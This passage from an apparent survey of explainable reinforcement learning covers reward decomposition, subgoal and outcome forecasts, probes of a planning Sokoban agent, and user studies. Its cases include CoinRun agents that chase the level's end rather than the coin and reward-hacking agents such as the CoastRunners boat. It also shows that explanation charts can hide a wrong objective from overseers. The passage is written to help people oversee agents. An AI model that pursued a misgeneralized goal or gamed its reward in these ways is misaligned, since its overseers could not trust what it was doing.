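CliffWorld is a grid containing cliffs, a monster, gold bars and treasure. Reaching a cliff, the monster or a treasure ends the episode. The grid is small enough that Juozapaitis and colleagues could calculate the true value of every component and check the explanations against those values. The neural-network versions of drQ and drSARSA learned the best policy, and their final component values were almost exactly right. The theoretical flaw in drSARSA made little difference here. HRA's values stayed far from the true ones.

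When the HRA agent reached the square directly below the treasure, it also behaved strangely, repeatedly moving right into a wall until the episode ended. Its component values showed why. Moving up would have collected the treasure and ended the episode, but for every other action HRA predicted nearly the same treasure reward plus a reward for gold.

Suppose the treasure is worth 15 and the distant gold is worth 8 after discounting. Moving up is worth 15. If the agent bumps into the wall instead, the treasure component is calculated as if the agent will go up next, which is worth 14.85 at a discount factor of 0.99, and the gold component is calculated as if it will set off for the gold, which is worth 8. The total is 22.85, so the agent bumps into the wall. The comparison is the same at the next step, so it does so again.

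Juozapaitis and colleagues conclude that HRA's explanations can mislead because the values don't reflect what the agent will do. The chart is a poor forecast, since the agent never gets the gold, but it accurately shows what produced the decision, because the agent chose its action by adding up these numbers. An engineer who wants to know why the agent is stuck needs to see that it falsely expects gold. An overseer would be wrong to read the bar for gold as a sign that the agent was on its way to the gold.

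### Comparing two actions

A chart for one action can be hard to interpret, because a component may be large whatever the agent does. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore compare the chosen action, $a_1$, with an alternative, $a_2$. The reward difference explanation (RDX) lists the difference for each component:

$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Suppose a spacecraft fires its main engine instead of doing nothing, and the differences are +5 for distance to the landing pad, +4 for safety, −3 for fuel and −3 for angle. Firing the engine is better by 3 overall.

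With many components, the list becomes long. The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) keeps only as many reasons as it needs to justify the choice:

1. Add up the disadvantages of the chosen action. Fuel and angle come to 6.
2. Find the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them. Distance alone is 5, which isn't enough, so the set needs both distance and safety, which total 9.
3. Remove the smallest advantage in that set. Without safety, 5 remains.
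4. Find the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs this remainder. Fuel alone is 3, so the set needs both fuel and angle, which total 6.

The last two steps show why both advantages are necessary. The MSX here contains all four components, so it doesn't shorten the explanation. If the angle difference were −1, the disadvantages would total 4 and distance alone would outweigh them. Removing distance would leave 0, so fuel alone would be enough for the last step, and the MSX would contain only distance and fuel.

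Safety would then be missing from the explanation, although it favoured firing the engine by 4. A missing component may have made no difference, or a large one that the MSX didn't need. An overseer who wants to know whether the agent takes safety into account at all should therefore ask for the full list. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines the charts with summaries of behaviour, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits the rewards by when they arrive.

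### What the bars showed in Lunar Lander

In Lunar Lander, an agent lands a simulated spacecraft by firing one of three engines or none. It earns 100 points for landing safely and loses 100 for crashing. Juozapaitis and colleagues separated these rewards from six smaller components. Two penalise fuel use, and the other four are shaping rewards, which encourage useful intermediate behaviour such as staying upright, approaching the pad, slowing down and touching the ground with the legs.

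The drQ and drSARSA agents learned to land safely, but the researchers were surprised to find that the shaping rewards almost entirely governed the agents' decisions. In one state near the pad, where avoiding a crash should have been the main concern, the MSX for firing the main engine consisted mostly of speed and distance to the pad.

This doesn't show that the agents had a wrong objective. They did land, and since different rewards can have the same best policy, we can't tell from the size of the shaping bars how the agents would have behaved without them. The result is still a useful warning, because shaping rewards can go wrong. The Skiing agent that stopped between the flags had been rewarded for getting close to them.

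The HRA agent preferred to crash. Shortly before one crash, its RDX showed that it rated doing nothing above firing the main engine because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Its values also contained an error unrelated to trade-offs. Some components that could only be penalties, such as the one for speed, had very large positive values. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's parameters. Adam could produce small positive values early in training, and the error grew because the agent used its own estimates as targets for later ones. The total alone would probably not have revealed the error, since a positive total is normal.

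### Value decomposition in agent design

In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) use the same idea to find out why training is going badly. They apply it to actor-critic methods, which train one network to choose actions (the actor) and another to estimate future reward (the critic). Their critic estimates the future reward from each component separately instead of giving a single total.

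Learning several values is harder than learning one. A simple version of MacGlashan and colleagues' agent did worse than the ordinary algorithm across eight environments. The ordinary algorithm keeps two critics and uses the lower estimate, to avoid overestimating. The simple version did worse partly because it applied this rule to each component separately, which makes the total too low. Suppose one critic estimates two components at 5 and 1, and the other estimates them at 2 and 3. The totals are 6 and 5, but taking the lower estimate for each component gives 2 + 1 = 3. The researchers instead use both values from the critic with the lower total. With this correction and a method for handling conflicts between components during training, the agent did about as well as the ordinary one.

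They also measure how much each component affects the choice of action. In these environments, an action is a set of continuous quantities, such as how hard to fire each engine, so there is no obvious alternative for an RDX to use. Their influence metric compares the direction in which the policy would improve with and without component *i*:

$$I_i = \lambda\,\lVert \nabla_a Q - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i} \rVert$$

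Here $Q_{\neg i}$ is the total without component *i*, and λ is a step size. The other components cancel out, so the influence depends on how steeply component *i* changes as the action changes. A fuel penalty of 2 that rises steeply with thrust may have more influence than a component worth 50 at every engine setting, which has none, so the component with the tallest bar on a chart is not necessarily the reason for the action.

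MacGlashan and colleagues describe three problems they diagnosed this way. In Lunar Lander, they compared each component's predicted reward with what the agent later received. The prediction for landing was wrong after touchdown. The simulator waits many steps before giving the landing reward, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait, so the agent could not tell how soon the reward would come. Adding a timer to the observations greatly improved the prediction.

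The second problem was another sign error. Predictions for the crash penalty drifted above 0, although a penalty can't be positive. Forcing them to stay negative made the values easier to interpret but didn't improve the agent's performance.

The third problem was a bad trade-off. A two-legged robot that had to walk over obstacles tended to stand still early in training. The influence metric showed that the penalty for falling dominated the reward for moving forward. When the researchers started with a very small penalty and gradually raised it to full strength, the robot made more progress and learned faster.

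This is good evidence that practitioners can use reward components to improve an agent. But all three diagnoses concern how well the agent learned from its reward. MacGlashan and colleagues also warn that the predictions apply only to the current policy. An engineer can't halve the fuel penalty on the chart to predict what a retrained agent would do.

### Cubes, bowls and the meaning of "shape"

*A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) ties a robot's reward components to properties of objects. In one simulation, a robot arm has to pick up cubes in a set order of colours and leave bowls where they are. One component rewards the right shape and the other the right colour. Each action is a complete grasp at a chosen point, because a small movement such as "left" could begin a reach for any of several objects.

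The robot chose correctly 90.93% of the time, compared with 87.64% for ordinary Q-learning, so splitting the reward didn't make it less capable. In one scene, it chose a blue cube over a red one:

| Object | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube (chosen) | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

Lu and colleagues gave these numbers to ChatGPT, which explained that the blue cube's better colour made up for its lower shape value. This explanation follows from the numbers, but both objects are cubes, and grasping any cube earns the full shape reward. The difference in "shape" must have come from something else, perhaps the chance of a successful grasp at each point or an error in the estimate. The label describes what the designer rewards, not the features that the network uses to predict the reward. Lu and colleagues caution that the explanations are only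 as reliable as what the agent has learned.

### Components that nobody wrote down

Some environments provide only a total reward. If the code for the reward function is available, a language model can split the total into components. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a model the function's Python code and asks it to identify the components and give each a concise name.

Without the code, an algorithm has to learn the components from the total, and a total can be split in infinitely many ways. Splitting the reward into two equal halves, or into the whole reward and a component that is always 0, explains nothing. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) rules out such splits by looking for components that an agent could collect separately.

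Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RD2*, instead try to make each component depend on as little of the state as possible, and different components depend on different parts of it. They tested this in a grid where finding treasure gives a reward of 2 and hitting a monster gives −2, so if both happen at once, the total is 0, the same as if nothing had happened. RD2 received only the total, but when both happened it predicted 1.92 for the treasure and −1.84 for the monster.

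The results in Atari games were less exact. In Gopher, where the player protects carrots from a burrowing gopher, filling a hole earns 0.15 and catching the gopher earns 0.8. In one frame where the agent caught the gopher, RD2 assigned 0.61 to the component that mainly tracked the gopher and 0.21 to the one that mainly tracked the ground. A person still had to look at what each component responded to and name the component.

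Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, connect each reward component to parts of the screen. They first tried ordinary heatmaps for the components in Gopher, and the one for the ground reward highlighted the scoreboard. They call this an error because the score is a result of the reward, not its cause. For an overseer, though, the highlight may be correct, since an agent's estimates can depend on a scoreboard even if they shouldn't. The Amidar agents described earlier played worse when researchers altered the displayed score.

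Lu and colleagues' own method trains a mask for each reward component that keeps only the parts of the state needed to predict that reward. It also trains the system to ignore features the researchers consider irrelevant, such as the score. In Gopher, the masks picked out the player and the gopher. To see how much the masks left out, the researchers compared the actions the agent would choose from the masked and full states. The actions matched 84.58% of the time in Gopher but only 65.75% in Ms. Pac-Man, where the rewards are harder to separate because Pac-Man has to eat an energy pill before she can eat ghosts. When the researchers stopped requiring the Ms. Pac-Man masks to be small and distinct, agreement rose to 88.16%, so in that game the tidier masks were less faithful to the agent's decisions.

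Components can be learned without the designer's labels, but RD2 and these masks still divide the reward that the environment gives. If an agent has learned to pursue something else, that objective may not be among the components.

### A bad reward or a bad estimate?

Reward components are particularly useful when the agent does what the reward encourages and the reward is wrong. For the CoastRunners boat that circled to hit the same targets, a chart of the components would have shown a large bar for targets and almost nothing for finishing the race. In Kangaroo, a list of objects couldn't show whether the agent punched monkeys for points or to clear its way to the joey. Separate bars for punching and for reaching the joey would show which reward made punching the better action.

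A strange preference can also come from a bad estimate. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a set of teaching exercises, gives an example in a small grid world where the instructor changes the reward for falling into a pit. Heading for a pit is the best policy only if this reward is above 7.774. With a reward of 20, the agent learned to end the episode in the nearest pit in all ten training runs, which was correct given the reward. With a reward of 5, an undertrained agent also headed for the pit, even though another policy was better. The exercise's creators at first mistook this second case for a badly specified reward.

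Splitting the reward, which the exercise doesn't do, should help to tell the two cases apart. With a pit reward of 20, all the bars could be accurate, and the large bar for falling into a pit would be the warning. With a reward of 5, at least one bar would have to be wrong, most likely the one for reaching the goal.

To find out which bar is wrong, someone has to compare the predicted rewards with those the agent collects, as MacGlashan and colleagues did. For an action the agent normally rejects, this means making it take that action once, letting it continue as usual and recording each kind of reward. This is easy in a simulation but could be dangerous with a real robot.

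### The coin bar in CoinRun

CoinRun is a much harder case because the agent has learned the wrong objective from a correct reward. The coin is the only source of reward, so there is only one component, and its Q-value is the whole Q-value. If the coin is 100 steps away, the "coin" bar should be about 9, whether the agent is going for the coin or only running to the right, because in training it will get the coin either way.

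Adding a component for the wall wouldn't help. Touching the wall earns nothing, so the wall's bar in an accurate chart is 0 for every agent. The chart for a wall-seeking agent would show "coin 9, wall 0". Both numbers would be correct, but an overseer would probably conclude that the agent was after the coin.

Langosco and colleagues did not split the reward, but their experiments show what such a coin bar would depend on. Their agents used PPO, an actor-critic method. Coins were the only source of reward, so the critic's estimate of future reward was an estimate of future coin reward. The researchers compared this estimate across 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. It was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. A bar labelled "coin" would therefore have been tall at the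 end of a level without a coin.

Gradient heatmaps were consistent with this result, highlighting the end wall at least as much as the coin. Langosco and colleagues accept that the coin might have had some effect on the estimate. The comparison of images is better evidence than the heatmaps, because it varied the coin and the position in the level separately.

Relabelling the bar "wall" would not have described the agent's objective either. In the test with the permeable end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the policy kept moving the agent right.

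This gap is possible because PPO's actor doesn't choose actions by comparing the critic's values. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by a weaker link between predictions and decisions when an algorithm trains its policy on the rewards the agent actually collected, as PPO largely does. Langosco and colleagues write that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values. A drQ agent doesn't have this problem, because it acts on the sum of its component values. The value shown in its coin bar could still depend on the wall, but that value would at least have helped produce the action.

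Some objectives would have no bar in the chart. The agents in the chest-opening game earned no reward for keys, so a chart could only have shown their detours for extra keys under "chests". A chart of the new reward would also have no bar for the preferences that Brown and Young's agents kept from an earlier stage of training.

The bars can therefore reveal a bad trade-off, a bad value estimate or a badly specified reward, but they may not reveal a wrong objective that earned the right reward in training. An overseer can learn more from them by moving the coin and comparing the coin bar with the number of coins the agent collects. If the bar stays high as the agent approaches a wall with no coin, the estimate depends on something other than the coin. The overseer would still have to watch where the agent goes, because the policy may not follow the estimate.

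## Do subgoals and expected outcomes show what the agent wants?

Reward components show how much an agent expects to gain, but not which states it is heading toward. Explanations based on subgoals and expected outcomes are meant to show this directly. Some agents set subgoals by design, others learn to predict what will follow each action, and at least one forms plans although nobody designed it to.

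### One policy sets targets for another

Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides a policy into levels. Typically, a high-level policy chooses a subgoal and a low-level policy chooses the actions that should achieve it. Saulières notes that researchers developed these agents to perform and generalise better, not to make their decisions explainable, though 12 of the 20 hierarchical methods in the survey focus on interpretability.

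Beyret, Shafti and Faisal (2019), in *Dot-to-Dot*, built a two-level agent for a simulated robot arm that has to move a cube to a marked position. The high-level policy $\pi_1$ receives the observation *o* and the end goal *g*, and proposes a subgoal. The low-level policy $\pi_0$ receives only the observation and that subgoal:

$$sg = \pi_1(o, g), \qquad a = \pi_0(o, sg)$$

Suppose the cube has to move 40 cm. The high-level policy might propose a point 20 cm away, and the low-level policy would push the cube towards it for a fixed number of steps. The last subgoal is always the end goal, so the low-level policy would then push the cube towards the 40 cm mark.

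Early in training, the subgoals are random points near the cube, which gives the low-level policy easy targets to practise on. The cube often misses them, but the agent can still learn from the attempt through hindsight experience replay, which treats a position the cube reached as if it had been the goal. In this way, the high-level policy learns which subgoals help with which goals.

The trained agent placed its subgoals on the tabletop, about halfway to the end goal, although the design also allowed it to choose points in the air or inside the table. Beyret and colleagues drew a heatmap of the high-level policy's Q-values for every possible subgoal on the table. After one round of training the values were nearly uniform, but by the end they peaked clearly between the cube and its destination.

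An overseer can trust that the low-level policy receives these subgoals, but it may not pursue them. In a second simulation, a robot hand had to turn a cube to a given orientation. It did not reach its first subgoal in time, but still reached the end goal. More importantly, the designers supply the end goal and force the last subgoal to match it. The subgoals would therefore lead to the intended goal even if the low-level policy had learned to push the cube somewhere else.

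### Learning what to expect alongside the Q-values

Most agents have no separate policy for choosing subgoals. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) try to explain an agent's action by the future states that contributed to its Q-value. They argue that nobody can recover these states from the Q-values after training. In their example, an agent chooses between two paths that both lead to a reward of 2. Both first moves have a Q-value of 2, so the Q-values don't show which path the agent expects to follow.

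Their solution is to learn a second quantity at the same time, which they call a belief map. For each action *a* in state *s*, the map **H**(*s*, *a*) lists every state and action that could follow, with the number of times the agent expects to encounter each one, discounted for delay. After a move to state *s′*, the agent updates the map by

$$\mathbf{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s,a) + \alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s',a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s,a)\right)$$

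where α is the learning rate, *a\** is the action with the highest Q-value in *s′*, and $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a list with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. This is the usual Q-learning update with visits in place of rewards. Multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results therefore gives the Q-value. If the only reward is a coin worth 10 and the map contains 0.9 discounted visits to it, the Q-value is 9. Yau and colleagues proved that the two stay consistent throughout training if both are stored in tables that start at zero.

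The map can reveal an agent's false expectations. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. Its map overstated the chance of eventually going bust after taking another card, which explained why it stopped drawing too early. Simulating the agent's future play gave different results, because a simulation shows what will happen rather than what the agent learned to expect.

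Yau and colleagues prove that Q-values alone are not enough to produce explanations of this kind after training. They conclude that producing them after training is impossible, but an overseer who can run the policy in a simulator, or examine the network's activations, has more information than the Q-values. The guarantee of consistency also fails for neural networks, which start from random parameters, and the researchers warn that the map could then misrepresent what an agent intends. Listing every possible state of a game played from pixels is also impractical, so they suggest predicting concepts instead. An explanation of a chess move could then be that it will lead to a pinned knight.

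### Splitting a Q-value by time step

A less demanding approach is to predict when rewards will arrive, without predicting the states in between. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, divide the Q-value into the expected rewards at each of the next *N* steps and a remainder for everything later:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\gamma^i r_{t+i+1}\right] + \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_{t+i+1}\right]$$

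Both expectations are for the same state, action and policy as the Q-value. The split is exact because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

Their example is a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 each, or up to a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are close, but the rewards behind them arrive at very different times:

| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Q-value |
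|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down (coins) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up (chest) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

To learn these numbers, the network needs more outputs and a different training rule. The rule trains its prediction for a reward five steps away to match, after discounting, the prediction it makes one step later for a reward four steps away. Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents with this method, and the new agents scored about as well as the originals in three games. In Space Invaders, the agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits a game where the player can only shoot periodically. In Breakout, separate heatmaps for near and distant rewards showed that the ball mattered most for a reward one step away, while the bricks mattered more for one 40 steps away.

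Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to outcomes other than reward in a method called temporal policy decomposition. For an outcome *c*, the prediction *h* steps ahead is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[c(s_{t+h},a_{t+h}) \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a\right]$$

If *c* is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, the expected value of *c* at a given step is the probability of the event at that step. The paper's examples include a taxi that may need to refuel. An explanation could show that the taxi will probably refuel in three steps if it turns left and will not refuel if it goes straight on.

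This is useful to an overseer because the event doesn't have to earn a reward. In CoinRun, an accurate reward chart would show no reward for reaching the wall, but the predicted probability of "touches the end wall" could be high. If the coin were on a ledge halfway along the level, a forecast of "coin 10%, wall 95%" would be a clear warning. However, the predictor would have to learn from levels where the coin and the wall are apart, because the original training levels give it no way to distinguish reaching the wall from getting the coin.

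The predicted timing of the reward could also be a clue to what the agent wants. Suppose the coin is 40 steps away and the wall at the end of the level is 100 steps away. If the agent predicts its reward at step 100, the prediction probably depends on the end of the level and not on the coin.

### A video of what happened last time

An overseer can also get an idea of what an agent might do from what it did in a similar situation. The dataset similarity explanation searches a recording of the agent's earlier play for the moment most like the present one, based on the network's internal activations, and shows a video of what the agent did next. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, found that these videos helped people more than three other explanations did, but people struggled most when different goals called for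 similar strategies.

The video shows real behaviour instead of a forecast that could be wrong, but it may not be relevant to a new situation. If someone moves the coin in CoinRun, the most similar moment in the training recordings will come from a level where the coin was beside the wall, so the video would show the agent running right and collecting the coin. The recordings would reveal the fault only if they included levels with the coin elsewhere.

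Experiential explanations compare two possible futures, the one the agent chose and one the user suggests. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train an extra model for each source of reward, such as a goal or a staircase the agent should avoid. Each model ignores whether the reward is positive or negative and estimates how strongly its source influences a state:

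$$U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s',a')$$

The system simulates both futures, averages these estimates along each path and puts the difference into words. If the user asks why a robot didn't go up, the answer might be that going up would take it closer to the stairs.

The maximum in the formula for these values assumes that the agent will head for the source from the next step on, even when the source is a staircase it has learned to avoid. A high value therefore means that the agent could easily reach the stairs, not that it expects to fall down them. The researchers' example explanation includes the phrase "I fear falling down the stairs", which overstates what the value shows. The agent also doesn't use these models when it chooses an action.

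### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

The most direct evidence about an agent's intended future comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box permanently stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had no built-in model of how the game works and no instructions to plan. Its network does three rounds of internal computation before each move. Earlier studies, including one by Taufeeque and colleagues, had found that agents with this design do better when given extra time to compute, which suggests planning but could have another explanation.

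Bush and colleagues looked for two concepts at every square of the 8 × 8 board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each concept could also take the value "never", for squares where that would not happen. They labelled each square using what the agent went on to do, and trained linear probes to predict the labels from the activations at that square alone. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Together, the predictions from activations usually formed connected paths for the agent and routes from boxes to targets.

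The routes develop in a way that resembles a search. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, giving it 15 extra rounds of computation, the probes' predictions of its later moves steadily improved. During training, the agent did not reliably benefit from extra time until these concepts were well developed.

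To find out whether the agent used the plan, the researchers edited it. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then changed the activations for squares on the short route by adding the probe's "never" direction, and changed those for one other square by adding a direction that pointed along the long route. The edit counted as successful only if the agent took the long route and solved the level. The table gives the success rates for edits to each of the network's three layers, with random directions of similar size for comparison.

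| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results for random directions varied widely, but the edits based on the probes did much better in every case. This is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plan. It also shows that an expected future can be recovered after training. That doesn't contradict Yau and colleagues' proof, because the activations contain information that a Q-value leaves out.

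However, the agent's plan is distinct from its objective. The edits changed the agent's route, but it still put every box on a target. The plan is valuable to an overseer because it shows where each box will end up. If the targets had always been beside a wall in training, an overseer could move them into the open and check where the planned routes ended before the agent pushed anything.

Such a plan may be harder to find in other agents. The researchers knew where to look in this network because its activations have the same layout as the board. They report similar evidence from a small version of Pac-Man and from another kind of network, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

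### When two objectives share a subgoal

Crossing the pit in CoinRun is a subgoal both for a coin-seeking agent and for one that is only heading right. We can express the value of a correct report of that subgoal as a change in the odds that the agent wants the coin:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{subgoal} \mid \text{wants the coin})}{P(\text{subgoal} \mid \text{heads right})}$$

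If both agents would certainly choose to cross the pit, the fraction is 1. An overseer who began with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the coin should keep those odds, however accurate the explanation is.

Now suppose the coin is on a ledge behind the agent, and the reported subgoal is to keep going right. A coin-seeking agent might choose this subgoal 10% of the time, perhaps to get round an obstacle, and an agent that only heads right might choose it 95% of the time. The odds that the agent is seeking the coin fall to 9 × 0.10 / 0.95, or roughly even. The overseer loses most of their confidence after a single subgoal because the two objectives usually lead to different subgoals in this situation.

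The game with keys and chests has the same problem. Fetching a key is a sensible subgoal for an agent that wants to open chests, but an agent that had come to value the keys themselves would also fetch one. The two agents' subgoals differ only once they have enough keys for all the remaining chests, so an overseer who checked the subgoals earlier would find nothing wrong.

### Intended or only foreseen?

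A forecast also includes things the agent isn't trying to bring about. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome from some other action would make that other action just as good. Suppose a robot surgeon operates to save a patient, and the patient dies from the operation. Not operating wouldn't become just as good if it also guaranteed the patient's death, so the robot did not intend the death.

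If a CoinRun agent were guaranteed the coin even when it stood still, and it had been running only to get the coin, standing still would be just as good as running. If it would still be better off running, it was not running for the coin, even if its forecast correctly included getting the coin.

The same definition counts useful intermediate outcomes as intended, so both CoinRun agents intend to cross the pit. The key-collecting agent is easier to test, because a designer could open all the chests and see whether it still fetches keys. Even this would not be conclusive, because the agent may never have encountered a level with no closed chests and might keep fetching keys out of habit.

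### Subgoals the agent cannot reach

Some agents use a generative model to propose future states to aim for, and the model may propose states the agent can't reach. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most such agents pursue these targets without checking whether they can be reached, and behave erratically as they do so. Some targets can never be reached, such as a position inside a wall, while others can't be reached from the agent's current situation, such as a room whose door locked after the agent left.

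Hindsight experience replay does little to prevent this by itself. Each goal it substitutes is one the agent reached, so the agent gets no examples of impossible goals. To address this, Zhao trains a separate evaluator that estimates whether a target is feasible and rejects it if not. This significantly improved the performance of several kinds of planning agent.

An impossible subgoal can make an agent look misaligned. An agent that keeps walking into a wall may seem to want to reach the wall, when it is trying to reach a nonexistent room that its model predicts is behind the wall. Reporting the subgoal helps here, because it shows that the agent needs a more accurate model of what is possible, not necessarily a different objective. But the evaluator checks only whether the agent can reach a target, not whether it should. The far end of a CoinRun level is reachable, so an agent that was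 wrongly heading there would pass the check.

### Subgoals that exist only in the description

Yau and colleagues cite an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that about 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour appeal to intentions. Explaining an agent's behaviour this way is risky, because a simple rule can produce moves that look like a series of subgoals. Someone watching the agent in the DistShift grid world might have said that it was going round the lava to get to the goal, although its decision tree contained no test for the goal.

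Dot-to-Dot and the Sokoban agent provide better evidence than this, because the low-level policy in Dot-to-Dot receives the subgoal as an input, and editing the Sokoban agent's plan changes its route. An overseer who has only the agent's behaviour as evidence can block the usual route and see whether the agent finds another way to the same place, or can remove the place. The permeable wall in CoinRun was a test of this kind, and the result counted against "get to the end wall" as a description of what the agent was trying to do.

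## Which explanations have helped people identify an agent's goal?

An explanation can be accurate without helping people identify the agent's goal. Testing whether it helps requires a study with human participants, and such studies are uncommon. Towers and colleagues point out that only 16 of the 74 papers in a survey by Milani and colleagues included one. Most such studies have asked people to predict the agent's next move, not to identify its goal.

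### One agent and four possible goals

Towers and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

- 1 for each dot eaten;
- 1 for each energy pill, and 1 for each ghost eaten while it was blue;
- 0.5 for each time step survived;
- −0.5 for each time step survived, so the agent did best by losing a life quickly.

In one study, 100 people saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and chose the agent's goal from four options. Each person answered four questions for each type of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

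| Explanation | What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset similarity | A video of what the agent did in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards | A graph and description of the rewards expected at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next move | 28.7% |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | A heatmap of what most affected the next move | 22.5% |

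Only the videos led to accuracy significantly above chance for all four goals. That accuracy ranged from 69.3% for the goal of getting pills and ghosts to 40.5% for the goal of getting dots. Of 100 answers from people who had seen a video of the agent that was trying to lose a life, 21 said it was trying to survive. Across all the explanations, nobody got more than 9 of their 16 questions right.

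The expected rewards ranked second because of a single goal. People identified the life-losing agent 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% for the other three. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign alone. The other graphs should have differed too, since an agent rewarded for surviving expects a small reward at every step, while one rewarded for dots expects larger rewards with gaps between them. But most people couldn't work out which pattern fitted which goal.

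With the sentence about the next action, people correctly identified survival as the goal 46.5% of the time, but they chose survival in 36% of all their answers (144 of 400), so they would have been right about that often when survival was the answer even if the sentence hadn't helped. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe an agent was trying to survive or eat dots rather than lose a life. An overseer with the same preference could easily overlook an agent with a strange goal.

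When people were shown saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for every goal. The researchers suggest that people expected the agent to respond to whatever they themselves would have considered important for a given goal. A bright ghost on the map is also hard to interpret, because ghosts matter both to an agent that avoids them and to one that hunts them.

### Reading priorities from reward bars

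Charts of reward components have done better in other studies. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested them with a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four areas of the map each turn. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies. The 124 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, worked through 14 of the agent's decisions. One group saw only the game, while the others also saw saliency maps, reward charts or both. Participants then described in their own words how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

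Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither. The researchers also found a significant difference between everyone who had seen reward bars and everyone who hadn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was only marginally significant (p = 0.086). The evidence for the bars is therefore somewhat stronger, although the study didn't show that they were enough by themselves.

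Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Eight people noticed that the agent wrongly expected large penalties for harming its allies, even when it was attacking enemies. It expected these penalties because its training method, a form of SARSA, had counted the random attacks it made while exploring. The trained agent seemed to attack allies only when it had no alternative.

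All eight people who noticed the problem had seen reward bars. About half of all participants had seen them, so if the bars made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 256. That overstates the evidence a little, because the researchers singled out this observation from 18 types of remark. Most people who saw the bars still missed the problem. The evidence for saliency maps is weaker. Fifteen people noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, sometimes going on what amounted to suicide missions. Ten of them had seen saliency maps, but we would expect seven or eight by chance.

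The agent's unfounded fear was an error in its value estimates, not a wrong objective. The example is still encouraging because nobody had told the participants to look for the fear.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues tested more directly whether reward bars reveal an agent's priorities. They ran one study with driving agents (127 participants after screening) and another with Pac-Man agents (159). The driving agents earned different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants compared these rewards two at a time and said which one the agent prioritized, or that it was indifferent.

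Some participants saw typical moments from the agent's play. Others saw a policy summary, a small set of moments in which the choice of action greatly affects the expected reward. An algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS selects these moments. In each group, half watched videos and half saw still images with reward bars.

The bars significantly improved people's answers in both environments, while the policy summaries helped only in Pac-Man. One of the harder questions concerned a driving agent called "Fast and Furious", which earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The table shows how often people compared these two priorities correctly.

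| Moments shown | Video, no bars | Still images with reward bars |
|---|---|---|
| Typical moments | 18% | 44% |
| Policy summary | 26% | 55% |

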